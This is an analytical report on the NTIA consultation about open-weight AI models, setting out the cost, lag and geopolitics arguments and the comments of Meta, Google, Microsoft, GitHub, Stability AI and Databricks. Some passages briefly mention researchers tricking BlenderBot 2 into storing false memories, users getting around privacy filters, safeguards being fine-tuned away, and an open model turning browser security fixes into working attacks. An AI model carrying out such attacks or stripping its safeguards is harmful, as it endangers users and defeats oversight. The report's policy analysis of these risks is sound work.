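Events have supported NTIA's point about computing power better than its prediction about the industry. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable model, o1-preview. Any company with suitable chips can sell access to an open model, and Nagle and Yue found that competition among these companies kept prices down. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models at roughly half the price per token of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Shares in two other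 Chinese developers, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell 35% and 17% around the release, although Taboga warns that other news was moving markets on the same days.

Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers for a while because it could not serve them all. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Taboga concludes that open weights shift profits within the industry without eliminating them, and that companies with chips, customers and established products keep an advantage. The AI newsletter Interconnects similarly predicts that the leading laboratories will form an oligopoly like today's cloud market, while many smaller firms share the revenue from open models.

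One study also gives some support to NTIA's suspicion about developers' motives. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used Hugging Face data to estimate what owners gain and lose by opening their models. The short-term benefits covered less than half of the immediate costs, so owners must expect some longer-term benefit. That benefit could be a dominant position, as NTIA feared, but the data would look much the same if developers merely hoped to attract users.

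### What researchers did with the weights

Watermarking is one of the best examples in Meta's comment. In 2022 Meta released OPT, a family of language models, and researchers at the University of Maryland used it to develop a way of marking text so that software can later recognise it as the work of a model. Their paper, *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), describes the method:

1. Before the model chooses each token, use the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list in a way that looks random.
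2. Slightly raise the scores of the green tokens, so that the model picks them more often.
3. To check a text later, recreate the lists and count the green tokens.

If half the vocabulary is green, about half the tokens in ordinary text will be green by chance. For a text of T tokens, of which g are green, the detector calculates:

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

With 140 green tokens out of 200, z is about 5.7. Ordinary text would score this high by chance less than once in 100 million times.

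The researchers had to adjust the model's scores at every step, which is simple for someone who has the weights and awkward or impossible through most APIs. This is the kind of benefit NTIA's test was meant to identify. But the researchers ran most of their experiments on a version of OPT with 1.3 billion parameters, far below the size of a dual-use foundation model, so a restriction on larger models would not have prevented the work. The watermarking method is also more useful to closed providers, because anyone who runs an open model can turn the watermark off.

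Another good example came from Google, which mostly kept its best models closed. Researchers there and elsewhere studied how language models memorise private or copyrighted text, and wrote that their work would have been impossible without the models and training data published by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. They had to know what text a model was trained on before they could tell what it had memorised. Meta did not publish Llama 2's training data, and told NTIA that requiring developers to give third parties access to such data would greatly increase the risk to privacy.

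Hugging Face gave four reasons why people who evaluate AI need open weights:

- Some tests require direct access. To measure a model's energy use, for example, researchers have to run it on hardware they control, and tests for memorisation or hidden bias may need internal values that APIs do not consistently provide.
- New tests are cheaper to develop on a local model. Hugging Face's own researchers worked out tests for bias in image generators on open models before applying them to commercial ones.
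- Developers have commercial reasons to present their own results favourably, for instance by choosing flattering measures or testing a different version from the one they sell.
- Results from an API may be unreliable, because the provider can change the model or rewrite users' prompts without telling them.

The need for direct access is the best argument for open weights. Developers' conflicts of interest are a good reason for independent testing, but independent testers could work through an API or a secure facility. A provider could also make results more reliable by keeping old versions available and disclosing what it does to prompts. In a comment that NTIA quoted, RAND said structured access, which gives different people different levels of access, could preserve many of the benefits of open weights with less risk.

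Developers of closed models decide which outsiders can test them and can withdraw that access. Anyone can test an open model without asking permission, and the developer may benefit from what they find. Meta said that after researchers tricked its chatbot BlenderBot 2 into remembering false information, it made BlenderBot 3 more resistant to the same attack. However, testing an open model does not show that a closed one is safe, as Hugging Face acknowledged when it asked for open models "substantially similar" to commercial products.

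NTIA concluded that outsiders need the weights for most useful testing of foundation models, but that the weights alone are not enough for the most thorough tests. It expected only a limited net benefit for research, because academics still lacked computing power and data and because developers of open models get less feedback from users. A shift to free models might also reduce the revenue that pays for expensive research.

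### Private data and medical models

The argument that running models locally keeps data private depends less on statistics. Hugging Face pointed out that API providers often store what users type, and cited Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 over data protection. Besides healthcare and finance, NTIA gave the example of cyber defence, where companies may want to analyse sensitive security data on their own machines.

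The benefit comes from running the model locally, however, and many users of open models do not. Everyone in Nagle and Yue's data was sending requests to a company's servers, whether the model was open or closed. The best open models have also become harder to run at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even with each parameter compressed to half a byte, it needs:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1,400 gigabytes

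That is ten times as much memory as the largest Llama 2 model needs without compression. A large hospital might buy the hardware, but a family doctor would have to use a much smaller model.

Running a model locally does not remove every privacy risk, because the model can still repeat personal information from its training data. Hugging Face conceded that access to the weights can make this information slightly easier to extract. Meta conceded that closed providers have an advantage because they can block prompts that seem designed to reveal personal details, although users often get around such filters. Taboga also notes that banks and hospitals often need a supplier contract that covers data handling and liability, and that a downloaded model does not come with one.

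Meta named two medical projects that built on Llama 2. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center was developing a model to answer questions about medical images in several languages, and the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute wanted to better match cancer patients with clinical trials. Hospitals have good reason to want to run such tools on their own machines. Both projects came from a Meta grant programme with more than 800 applicants, and Meta described what the teams planned to build but reported no results.

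Better evidence on quality has appeared since. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) compares nine models on decisions about cancer treatment. Six of them scored no higher than a cheaper model in the test. Two of the other three were open-weight models from Zhipu AI. One of these, GLM-5, cost $2.07 to test, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $38.60 and offered no better combination of score and price. The researchers also list local use and being able to inspect the weights as advantages for hospitals. However, they ran the test through APIs, so the costs leave out the machines and staff that a hospital would need to run GLM-5 itself.

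### Meta's list of government uses

Meta told NTIA that the US government used AI, "including open foundation models", in many ways. Only one of its six examples was clearly an open foundation model.

| Agency | What Meta described | Was it an open foundation model? |
|---|---|---|
| NASA | A model for analysing satellite data, built with IBM and published on Hugging Face | Yes, but with only about 100 million parameters |
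| National Institutes of Health | A public set of 32,000 CT scans, released in 2018 | No, it was a dataset |
| Department of Agriculture | Machine learning to predict crop production from satellite images | Meta did not identify one |
| Department of Defense | Project Maven, which analysed drone footage and initially used TensorFlow | No, TensorFlow is a software library |
| Census Bureau | Image models that find housing units in satellite pictures | Meta did not identify one |
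| General Services Administration | Chatbots and virtual assistants for public services, in a blog post from 2017 | Meta did not identify one |

The NASA model is a fair example of the benefits of openness. IBM fine-tuned it to map floods and wildfires, and others could adapt it to track deforestation or predict harvests. But it was far too small to be a dual-use foundation model, so it is weak evidence on whether the government should restrict those. The other examples show that agencies found AI, open data and free software useful, which nobody in the consultation disputed.

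After the list, Meta added that agencies and contractors were "already using or proposing to use Llama 2". This was the most relevant claim in the passage, but Meta's only source for it was a newspaper article about the Department of Homeland Security. Meta did not explain there what the department was doing with the model, how far the work had progressed or why a closed model would not have worked as well.

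Meta's argument about classified work was better, although the company gave no example. An agency can run an open model on computers with no connection to the outside world and use it with secret information. A closed-model developer could install its model on the government's machines, but the agency would need the developer's agreement and might not be allowed to inspect or retrain the model.

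## Would comparable open models have appeared anyway, in the United States or China?

A ban on publishing weights achieves little if people can soon download an equally good model from someone else. Meta told NTIA that this would happen because closed and open models were converging. It expected open models to match and then exceed closed ones, and wrote that there was no evidence or reason to believe otherwise. NTIA accepted part of this argument, noting that the risks will persist whatever the United States does if other countries able to build such models do not restrict their weights.

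The argument is awkward for Meta, though, because if a comparable open model would have appeared without Llama 2, then Llama 2 added little benefit as well as little danger. A developer can't fairly discount the harm because a substitute was likely and still take full credit for the good.

### What the commenters predicted

Meta's example of convergence between open and closed models was that Llama 2 beat GPT-3 on many benchmarks. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, and by the time Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, OpenAI was selling GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The research firm SemiAnalysis later compared models from that period on a composite of benchmark scores, where 100 is the best result of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker of OpenAI's two models, scored 75.7, and the largest Llama 2 scored 39.9.

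NTIA had also asked how long open models take to match closed ones. Meta replied that nobody could estimate this in general, and mostly discussed instead how quickly outside programmers can get a model running. Meta was confident that the gap was closing, which seems hard to justify if it couldn't say how large the gap was.

Hugging Face wrote that a comparable open model had followed every recent prominent closed one. Its example was GPT-3, which was matched in 2022 by Meta's OPT and by BLOOM, from the BigScience research collaboration. The claim was too strong in March 2024, when GPT-4 was a year old. By SemiAnalysis's measure, no open model matched even GPT-3.5 Turbo until Meta released Llama 3.1 405B that July.

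Hugging Face also cited a report that the company Databricks had trained a competitive model for $10 million, and inferred that neither cost nor trade secrets would restrict the best models to a few developers. The example shows that catching up with existing models can be cheap, but it is not evidence that developing a leading model is cheap.

OpenAI predicted that the abilities of the best models of 2024 would "eventually proliferate widely", and used this to argue for better defences. It gave no date, so the prediction is hard to disprove but not very informative. Even if it is right, restrictions could be worthwhile, since a delay of two years could be valuable.

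Withers, writing for the Washington think tank CNAS, forecast the opposite, that open models might fall further behind. Withers expected training a leading model to cost more than $1 billion within a few years, which some developers could not afford, especially if they gave the model away. Companies had also become secretive. OpenAI had described GPT-3's design and training data, but GPT-4, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude 3 came without such details. Good public text was running short, so progress would depend more on data that companies bought, generated or kept private. And closed developers had started to sell cheaper and faster models, which threatened a traditional advantage of open ones.

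His example was Mistral AI, which had published the weights of its earlier flagship models but not those of Mistral Large. In a post on X, its chief executive asked for patience, explaining that 1,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips "only got us that far"; Meta was planning to own 350,000.

### How to measure the lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of benchmark results from the testing company Artificial Analysis. He took the score of an open-weight model and looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. The lag on any day t is then:

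lag = t − first day a closed model reached the score of the best open model available on day t

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because nobody had published a better open model. The lag grows daily until a better open model comes out, so lags measured on release day make open models look closer than they usually are.

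| Open-weight model | Weights published | Country | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | United States | 175 |

The research group Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the lag over every day in a period. It found an average of four months for 1 January to 28 May 2026. It had earlier found a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

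To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch also draws repeated random samples from its benchmark results, recalculates its index each time, and counts an open model as caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. This test is lenient because a model that is probably worse can still pass. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag rose from four months to six.

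The choice of benchmarks can matter as much. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker that uses another Artificial Analysis index, DeepSeek-V3 was 9.8 months behind at its release in December 2024, the widest gap on record. SemiAnalysis considered the same model about level with GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. According to the tracker, the gap has since shrunk to between two and three and a half months.

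Open models are further behind in hacking, one of the abilities that worried NTIA. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reaches the estimate in its title by comparing closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a similar estimate of four to seven months from Britain's AI safety institute. Open models are still dangerous despite this lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

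Epoch thinks its figures may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models.

None of this amounts to convergence. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, an evaluation group that measures how long a task, timed by how long it takes a person, a model can complete half the time. For closed models that length doubles every 5.5 months, and open models are about 4.4 months behind. The ratio between them is therefore:

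2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model can manage a 12-hour task, the best open model can manage one of about 7 hours. If the lag stays at 4.4 months, the ratio stays the same, but the difference in hours keeps growing. Mozilla also estimates that open models are improving faster, with the length of task they can manage doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year, but the average lag Epoch measures has risen slightly. The newsletter Interconnects AI says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. This description fits the measurements better than Meta's claim does.

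### Why rising costs did not widen the gap

Withers was right that leading would become more expensive, but catching up has remained much cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and scored 150 on Epoch's index. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148 less than six months later. Its training took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations:

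(5.8 × 10^24) / (6.6 × 10^25) ≈ 0.09

Moonshot came close to GPT-5's score with about a tenth of the computing. Epoch calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, but even if that estimate were double the true figure, Moonshot would have needed less than a fifth of the computing. The calculation leaves out salaries and failed experiments. Developers can also save work by training a model on a closed model's answers, a method called distillation, but those that do still depend on another developer to build a leading model first.

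Cost seems to have had more influence on which companies publish weights. Withers had singled out Meta as committed to releasing ever more powerful models, but in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which Epoch lists as available only through an API. Meta had warned NTIA that publishing an expensive model may make no business sense. Mistral, by contrast, published the weights of Mistral Large 2 in July 2024, though only for research and other non-commercial use.

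### The vacuum, 5G and encryption

Meta argued that if the United States restricted open models, other countries would be eager to supply their own instead. It said developers around the world would then build on foreign models, which might not reflect American values and might be subject to the laws of unfriendly governments. Meta called this the most severe of the risks NTIA had asked about.

Meta's evidence that foreign companies could supply comparable open models was mixed. It listed models from Tencent, Baidu, Alibaba and a research institute in the United Arab Emirates, but relied on the developers' own claims about them. Tencent and Baidu had not published the weights of those models. Meta also noted that the Chinese government had made open-source AI a stated policy goal, which was a better reason to expect more Chinese releases.

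Meta gave two historical precedents. The first concerned 5G mobile networks. In May 2019, the Commerce Department restricted exports of American technology to the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. American engineers were then unsure whether they could discuss technical designs at standards meetings that Huawei attended, and some stayed away until the department clarified the rules in June 2020. Meta wrote that this had "facilitated market dominance by Huawei".

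That conclusion is hard to believe. Huawei was already the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment before the restriction, so a year of confusion at standards meetings cannot have created its lead. Its main competitors in 5G networks were Sweden's Ericsson and Finland's Nokia. The passage Meta quoted also concerns participation in the meetings, not market share. The episode does show that a vague rule can lead companies to withdraw from activities it doesn't forbid, which is a good reason to write any restriction on weights carefully.

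NTIA suggested that stricter jurisdictions may be better placed to set international standards, even if they lose some innovation, because countries looking for a way to regulate AI may copy rules that already exist.

Encryption is a better precedent. In the 1990s, the American government treated strong encryption as a weapon and limited its export. Netscape therefore offered one version of its web browser at home, with 128-bit keys, and another abroad, with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has only

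2^40 ≈ 1.1 trillion

possible values, and in 1995 a French student found one in eight days by trying them on borrowed computers. Foreign programmers could write strong encryption themselves, because the mathematics was public. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000, but some websites continued to support the weak version, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still exploit it.

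Meta was right that controls on encryption were counterproductive, but model weights differ from encryption in three important ways. A competent programmer could write encryption software at little cost, whereas building a leading model takes a large team and thousands of chips, some of which the United States can withhold. Weak encryption also exposed ordinary customers to attack, but a company that keeps its weights private can still sell its best model to foreigners through an API. Finally, encryption mostly protects people, while a general-purpose model can also help an attacker.

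Restrictions on encryption and on open model weights both stop working once foreigners can supply an equivalent. In July 2024, NTIA could still write that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models developed elsewhere. The encryption analogy has become much stronger since then, because China now supplies the best open-weight models.

### American weights in rival hands

Before Chinese models took the lead, the main concern was that China would use American ones. NTIA thought that publishing American weights could both serve and harm American interests.

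Foreign companies and governments might adopt an American model instead of paying to develop their own. This would help the United States set international norms and strengthen its ties with countries that support open models, such as South Korea, France and Poland. Developing countries might rely less on models from hostile states. NTIA added that applications built on American weights would not necessarily uphold democratic values. Fine-tuning can move a model toward or away from those values. In 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to remove Chinese censorship.

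A rival state that used an American model with open weights could avoid the cost of training its own and spend the money on something else. It could also study the model's design and adapt the model for target recognition, combat simulation or drone swarms without the developer's knowledge. NTIA wrote that some foreign actors were already experimenting with AI for military and intelligence purposes, but concluded that nobody knew how much open weights added to such research.

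Hugging Face doubted that open models added much. It told NTIA that a state wanting to use such models for an attack would probably prefer to build its own.

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a chatbot called ChatBIT on an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model. They fine-tuned it on about 100,000 military dialogue records to help process intelligence and support operational decisions. NTIA might have had this case in mind. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called the work unauthorised. A few days later, it announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

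ChatBIT shows that military researchers in a rival state will use American weights if they can, even if the licence forbids it. It is weak evidence of a military advantage. The researchers did not show that the army had put ChatBIT into service, and without Llama they could probably have used one of the models of similar size that Chinese companies had published by then.

The argument about chips seemed stronger. Since 2022, the United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China, partly to slow the training of powerful models. Withers warned that open weights let Chinese companies get around the controls by downloading models that they might not be able to train. The size of the gift is easy to estimate. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb required:

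6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 operations

Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about one-eleventh of the computing Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights it gave away. But DeepSeek-V3 came out only five months after Llama 3.1 405B and scored higher, 94 to 86, on SemiAnalysis's measure. The free weights had therefore saved Chinese developers much less computing than Meta used to train them. Running a downloaded model also takes chips, so the export controls still limit how many people or weapons it can serve.

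Chinese laboratories may have benefited more from knowing how Llama was built than from having its weights. Withers noted that the leading ones had used Llama's design and training process to build models that performed about as well, and that such insights can matter for longer than the weights. Meta had described both the design and the training process in research papers. A ban that covered only weights would have left those papers available, although anyone with the weights can also see the design and experiment with it.

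Withers also saw an advantage in letting rivals depend on American models, because those rivals might then do less research of their own. He suggested encouraging the spread of models roughly as good as China's or slightly better, while discouraging the release of the most advanced ones. This approach could work only while the United States was ahead in open models.

### Chinese models take the lead

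By August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, the service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights, according to Mozilla. Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, but Chinese models lead in ability too. On the index that Raschka used, the scores on 3 December 2026 were:

| Model | Access | Score | Days behind the closed models |
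|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed, United States | 368 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open weights, China | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo | Open weights, United States | 323 | 177 |

American companies had already tried to respond. OpenAI published two gpt-oss models in August 2025. The larger scored 141 on Epoch AI's index, while an open-weight model that Alibaba had released eleven days earlier scored 146. Amazon published Ergo on 1 December 2026 and promoted it as an American alternative to Chinese models (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, 2026). In Raschka's comparison, Ergo scored 14 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had come out about four weeks earlier.

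Chinese companies don't release the weights of all their models either. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API. If Chinese developers face the same commercial pressure as Meta, they could also stop giving away their best models.

Meta feared that foreign companies would fill the gap if the United States restricted the release of weights. This has largely happened without any such restriction. Chinese models took the lead among open models, while Meta itself withheld the weights of Muse Spark. This supports Meta's view that foreign companies were able to fill the gap, but it also shows that leaving American developers free to publish weights was not enough to keep them ahead.

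The Chinese lead has made a purely American restriction much less useful. If Meta had withheld Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, users would have waited at most five months for a comparable open model, assuming that DeepSeek did not need Llama to build V3. On 3 December 2026, withdrawing every American open-weight model would not have lowered the best score available for download. Without the Chinese models, the lag would have been 177 days instead of 93.

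## What did Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and the smaller developers argue?

Microsoft and Google sold closed models and gave away smaller open ones, so neither had a clear interest in arguing for only one side. Both praised open weights in their comments to NTIA and described abilities that might justify limits on future models. Most of the smaller developers saw less danger. Databricks, which sells data and AI software to businesses, went furthest and argued that companies should be free to publish the weights of even the most capable models. There is no clear evidence that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, filed a comment.

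### Google's higher bar for open models

Google saw signs of misuse in some open models, but thought that the benefits of many of them still clearly outweighed the risks. It was more worried about later models that might be good at deception, manipulation, hacking or copying themselves, and favoured "a strong presumption against making their weights openly available". This went further than Meta, which had conceded only that some models should stay closed.

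Google gave six reasons why open weights can be riskier than an API:

1. Nobody can withdraw the weights after release.
2. Criminals can fine-tune the model, whatever the licence forbids.
3. Someone can hide malicious code in a download, and a flaw in one model can spread to every model that others derive from it.
4. The provider of a closed model can correct faults centrally, such as invented facts or leaks of personal data.
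5. Some abilities may emerge only when many people use the model, so a developer may release it in the mistaken belief that the added risk is small.
6. Each developer may ignore what its release adds to everyone else's, and users can chain several models together.

Google anticipated the "slippery slope" criticism of marginal risk in its point about combined releases. But it also advised NTIA to compare open models with existing tools such as search engines, and it offered no way to track the total risk.

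On abilities that emerge late, Google cited a 2023 survey by Tom Davidson and colleagues of ways to improve a finished model, such as better prompts or software that lets it use tools. Most of these methods raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have done, and some by more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. If someone applied a twentyfold improvement to a model trained with 10^25 operations, it would perform like one trained with

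20 × 10^25 = 2 × 10^26

operations, which is above the executive order's reporting threshold of 10^26. Many of these methods also work through an API, but the provider can then see what customers are doing and intervene.

Google said it had held its open Gemma models to a higher standard than its closed ones. It tested them for help with weapons, hacking and autonomous replication, and deliberately fine-tuned the base model to behave as badly as possible. OpenAI published a similar test of gpt-oss 17 months later. Google told NTIA only that the results raised no concerns, and gave no scores or thresholds. The Gemma models had 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, so this result was unsurprising and is little guide to larger models.

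Google argued that open releases should meet a higher standard than closed ones because a developer can do less to limit harm after an open release. OpenAI wanted the same assessment of catastrophic risk for both.

Google's most impressive figure on the benefits of open weights was that 1.5 million biology researchers use AlphaFold. But Google also runs a free database of AlphaFold's predictions, and researchers who only look up protein structures there do not need the weights. A smaller but more relevant example is that outside developers adapted Gemma to work in 15 Indian languages within 26 days of its release. Google gave no evidence of how well the adapted model worked, but it could plausibly benefit people whose languages a large provider might neglect.

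### Microsoft on severity and probability

Microsoft distinguished how likely a harm is from how severe it would be, and argued that wide distribution mainly affects the likelihood. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it said, the possible damage may be so great that the right policy is the same however many people have access. Sufficiently dangerous capabilities could then justify a licence requirement or export limits for both open and closed models.

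This is a good reason not to exempt closed models, but Microsoft went too far in setting distribution aside. Suppose that one user in a million would use a model to carry out an attack. The expected number of attacks is then:

- with 1,000 approved users: 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001
- with 10 million downloads: 10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10

A government might tolerate a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack but not a ten-in-a-thousand chance. Distribution therefore matters unless even the smaller risk is intolerable.

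Microsoft cited the RAND study of biological attack planning as an example of how a developer might conclude that a model adds nothing to what is already on the internet. It reported no experiment of its own and left out its best first-hand evidence, the case of the state-linked hackers it had helped OpenAI disrupt.

Microsoft suggested a specific test called WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that measures knowledge related to weapons and hacking. A developer could run it before publishing a model and, if the score is worrying, use a technique called CUT to make the model "unlearn" the dangerous material. This is more useful than counting refusals because it targets what the model knows. But a high score does not prove that someone can build a weapon with the model's help, and later fine-tuning may restore the removed knowledge.

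Microsoft also argued that safety measures inside a model are necessary but not enough. It quoted the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that safety depends largely on where and how people use a model. This argument is more reassuring about accidents than deliberate misuse, because a criminal can leave out the filters a company would add.

Microsoft offered little evidence on the benefits of open models. It cited the same $8.8 trillion estimate of open-source software's value as Hugging Face, and noted that developers use open models to filter content and detect misuse of AI. Its own research on small models was more informative. Microsoft reported that Phi-2, with only 2.7 billion parameters, could outperform much larger models, partly because developers had become better at choosing training data. If small models keep improving like this, a rule that covers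 only models with tens of billions of parameters will miss a growing share of the capable ones.

### Does GitHub agree with Microsoft?

Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub (2024) sent NTIA its own comment on the same day and agreed with Microsoft on most of the basics. Both companies wanted to measure marginal risk, judge complete AI systems and not just models, and act against harmful uses instead of open-source development. Both also thought staged release could be useful for some models.

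GitHub was more optimistic about openness. It divided the risks into reckless use, such as relying on a biased model for important decisions, and malicious use, such as fraud. It thought that open weights added no risk of reckless use, and that published documentation and data could even reduce it. That is too strong, because a careless company can ignore the documentation, and the developer of an open model cannot make the company install a correction.

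GitHub conceded that open weights add risk when the user is malicious. It thought the added risk was small for governments, which can train their own models, and larger for individuals and groups that cannot. It also argued that the danger depends on how many people have the necessary skills. Few people can fine-tune a model, more can run one, and almost anyone can use a finished app. GitHub therefore wanted close scrutiny of apps that make misuse easy, particularly those for making deepfakes.

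This helps explain why apps built on Stable Diffusion did so much harm. But it weakens GitHub's claim that a shortage of expertise limits the risk, since one skilled person can serve thousands of unskilled ones. The focus on apps also suited GitHub because it hosted models but, as it pointed out, did not let people run them directly on its site.

GitHub's most distinctive argument was that the spread of open models makes society more resilient. When many security researchers look for software flaws, developers repair them, and governments find it harder to keep a secret stock of flaws for future attacks. GitHub thought that small-scale misuse by individuals could similarly prompt people to build defences. This is plausible for hacking, where a software company can issue a patch, but much less so for fake sexual images, where the victim has nothing to patch. Microsoft also praised open research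 for improving security, but did not suggest that misuse itself could be useful.

Microsoft and GitHub disagreed about licences. Microsoft supported terms that promote safety, such as those in OpenRAIL, a family of licences that forbids certain uses of a model. But American export rules largely exempt material that anyone may freely obtain and distribute, and Microsoft worried that a model with a more responsible licence might lose that exemption. GitHub shared this concern but disliked the licences, which it said were often ambiguous, could contradict one another and did not change malicious users' intentions. GitHub is right about malicious users, but a clear licence can still influence a company that wants to avoid a lawsuit.

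Google and GitHub both cited a survey by Davidson and colleagues. Google used it to argue for caution before release, while GitHub used it to argue that evaluators should test a model together with its tools and software, and warned against focusing too narrowly on users who fine-tune safeguards away.

GitHub opposed immediate restrictions more directly than Microsoft did, though their comments do not flatly contradict each other. Microsoft named weapons-related abilities that could justify restrictions, while GitHub asked the government to clarify which abilities and performance levels might count against open release. Microsoft seems to have thought more about what the exceptions should be, and GitHub more about the consequences of defining them badly.

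### Stability AI counts the copies

Stability AI's *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) contains some of the most detailed data in the consultation. The company, which took over development of Stable Diffusion in late 2022, counted 78,493 models on Hugging Face that people had derived from 18 popular open families. It argued that this showed a wave of "grassroots innovation". These were the five families with the most downloads among the ten in its table:

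| Family | Original developer | Derived models | Downloads of derived models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Google | 44,395 | 237.6 million |
| Llama | Meta | 12,132 | 11.6 million |
| T5 | Google | 13,547 | 7.5 million |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral AI | 4,955 | 4.5 million |
| SDXL | Stability AI | 2,036 | 0.9 million |

The count shows that thousands of people had used open weights to make something of their own. But derived models from all ten families had about 263 million downloads, and BERT's share was:

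237.6 / 263 ≈ 0.90

BERT mostly classifies and analyses text, and the largest version Google published in 2018 had about 340 million parameters. Nine-tenths of the downloads were therefore of a different kind of model from the one the President had asked about. The figures for Llama are more relevant. More than 4,500 developers had published their own versions of Llama, although that number does not show how useful the versions were.

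Stability AI also argued that open models were catching up faster. By its account, an open model took about 28 months to approach the performance of OpenAI's GPT-2, but Llama 2 took only about eight months to rival GPT-3.5. The first of these figures is wrong, because OpenAI itself published the full weights of GPT-2 in November 2019, nine months after announcing the model. With that correction, the lag barely changed:

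9 months for GPT-2, 8 months for GPT-3.5

The comparison with GPT-3.5 is also too favorable to Llama 2 because it relies on a single benchmark, MMLU. Llama 2 was still far behind on SemiAnalysis's broader measure.

The company used MMLU again to show that people could run useful models on a phone or laptop. It said that some small models managed nearly half of GPT-4's performance at about a thousandth of the size. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so random guessing scores 25%. GPT-4 scored about 86%, and a model with half that score would get 43%. Measured from the level of guessing, the small model does less well:

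(43 − 25) / (86 − 25) ≈ 0.3

That may still be enough for a simple task on a private device.

Stability AI described four layers of defence against misuse: safer training, filtering by the company that hosts the model, laws against harmful conduct, and detection by social media platforms. It claimed that together they were effective but did not measure this. If, for example, each layer independently stopped half of all attempts, about 6% would get through all four. Someone who fine-tunes a private copy avoids the first two layers, so 25% of those attempts would succeed.

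Stability AI had a particular reason to address the use of models for sexual abuse, since NTIA's main example was Stable Diffusion 1.5. According to a footnote, another company, Runway, had released that version. Stability AI said it filtered unsafe material from the training data of its own models. But it also wrote that Stable Diffusion generated up to 80% of AI-generated images, which presumably includes images from the versions it had not released.

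It agreed with Microsoft that openness may be the wrong test for weapons risks. It argued that if a single theft or misuse could be catastrophic, a rule should cover any weights without strong security, including those of closed models that a company uses only internally. This is a sensible point, and such a rule would burden both open and closed developers.

Stability AI also made a constitutional argument. In *Bernstein*, a 1990s encryption case, an American appeals court treated a licence requirement for publishing source code as a restraint on free speech. Stability AI quoted the decision and argued that limits on model weights would face similar scrutiny. The precedent is weaker than it looks because the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never issued a final ruling. Model weights also differ from source code because nobody can read billions of them as an argument or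 an explanation, the way a programmer can read code to understand another's ideas.

### Databricks and openness at the frontier

Databricks took the most radical position. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, it believed that the benefits of open models substantially outweighed their marginal risks, so developers should be free to publish weights "even at the frontier level". It also believed that responsibility should fall mainly on whoever deploys a capable AI system to consumers or for a high-risk purpose. On the day the comments were due, Databricks published the weights of DBRX, its own 132-billion-parameter model, so a restriction could have affected it directly.

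There was a reasonable case for this view in early 2024. OpenAI's biology experiment had found no statistically significant benefit from using GPT-4, and nobody had shown that a more open version would have been catastrophic. Publishing the best models would also have given outside researchers access to models similar to the ones companies were selling, which Hugging Face considered important for useful safety research.

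But the argument from marginal risk is weakest for frontier models. Publishing a model adds little danger when people can already download similar ones, but there is no open model comparable to the best model in existence. The only close comparison may be with closed models, whose providers can monitor users and cut them off. Frontier models also keep improving, so evidence that GPT-4 was fairly harmless cannot justify publishing a much more capable model two years later.

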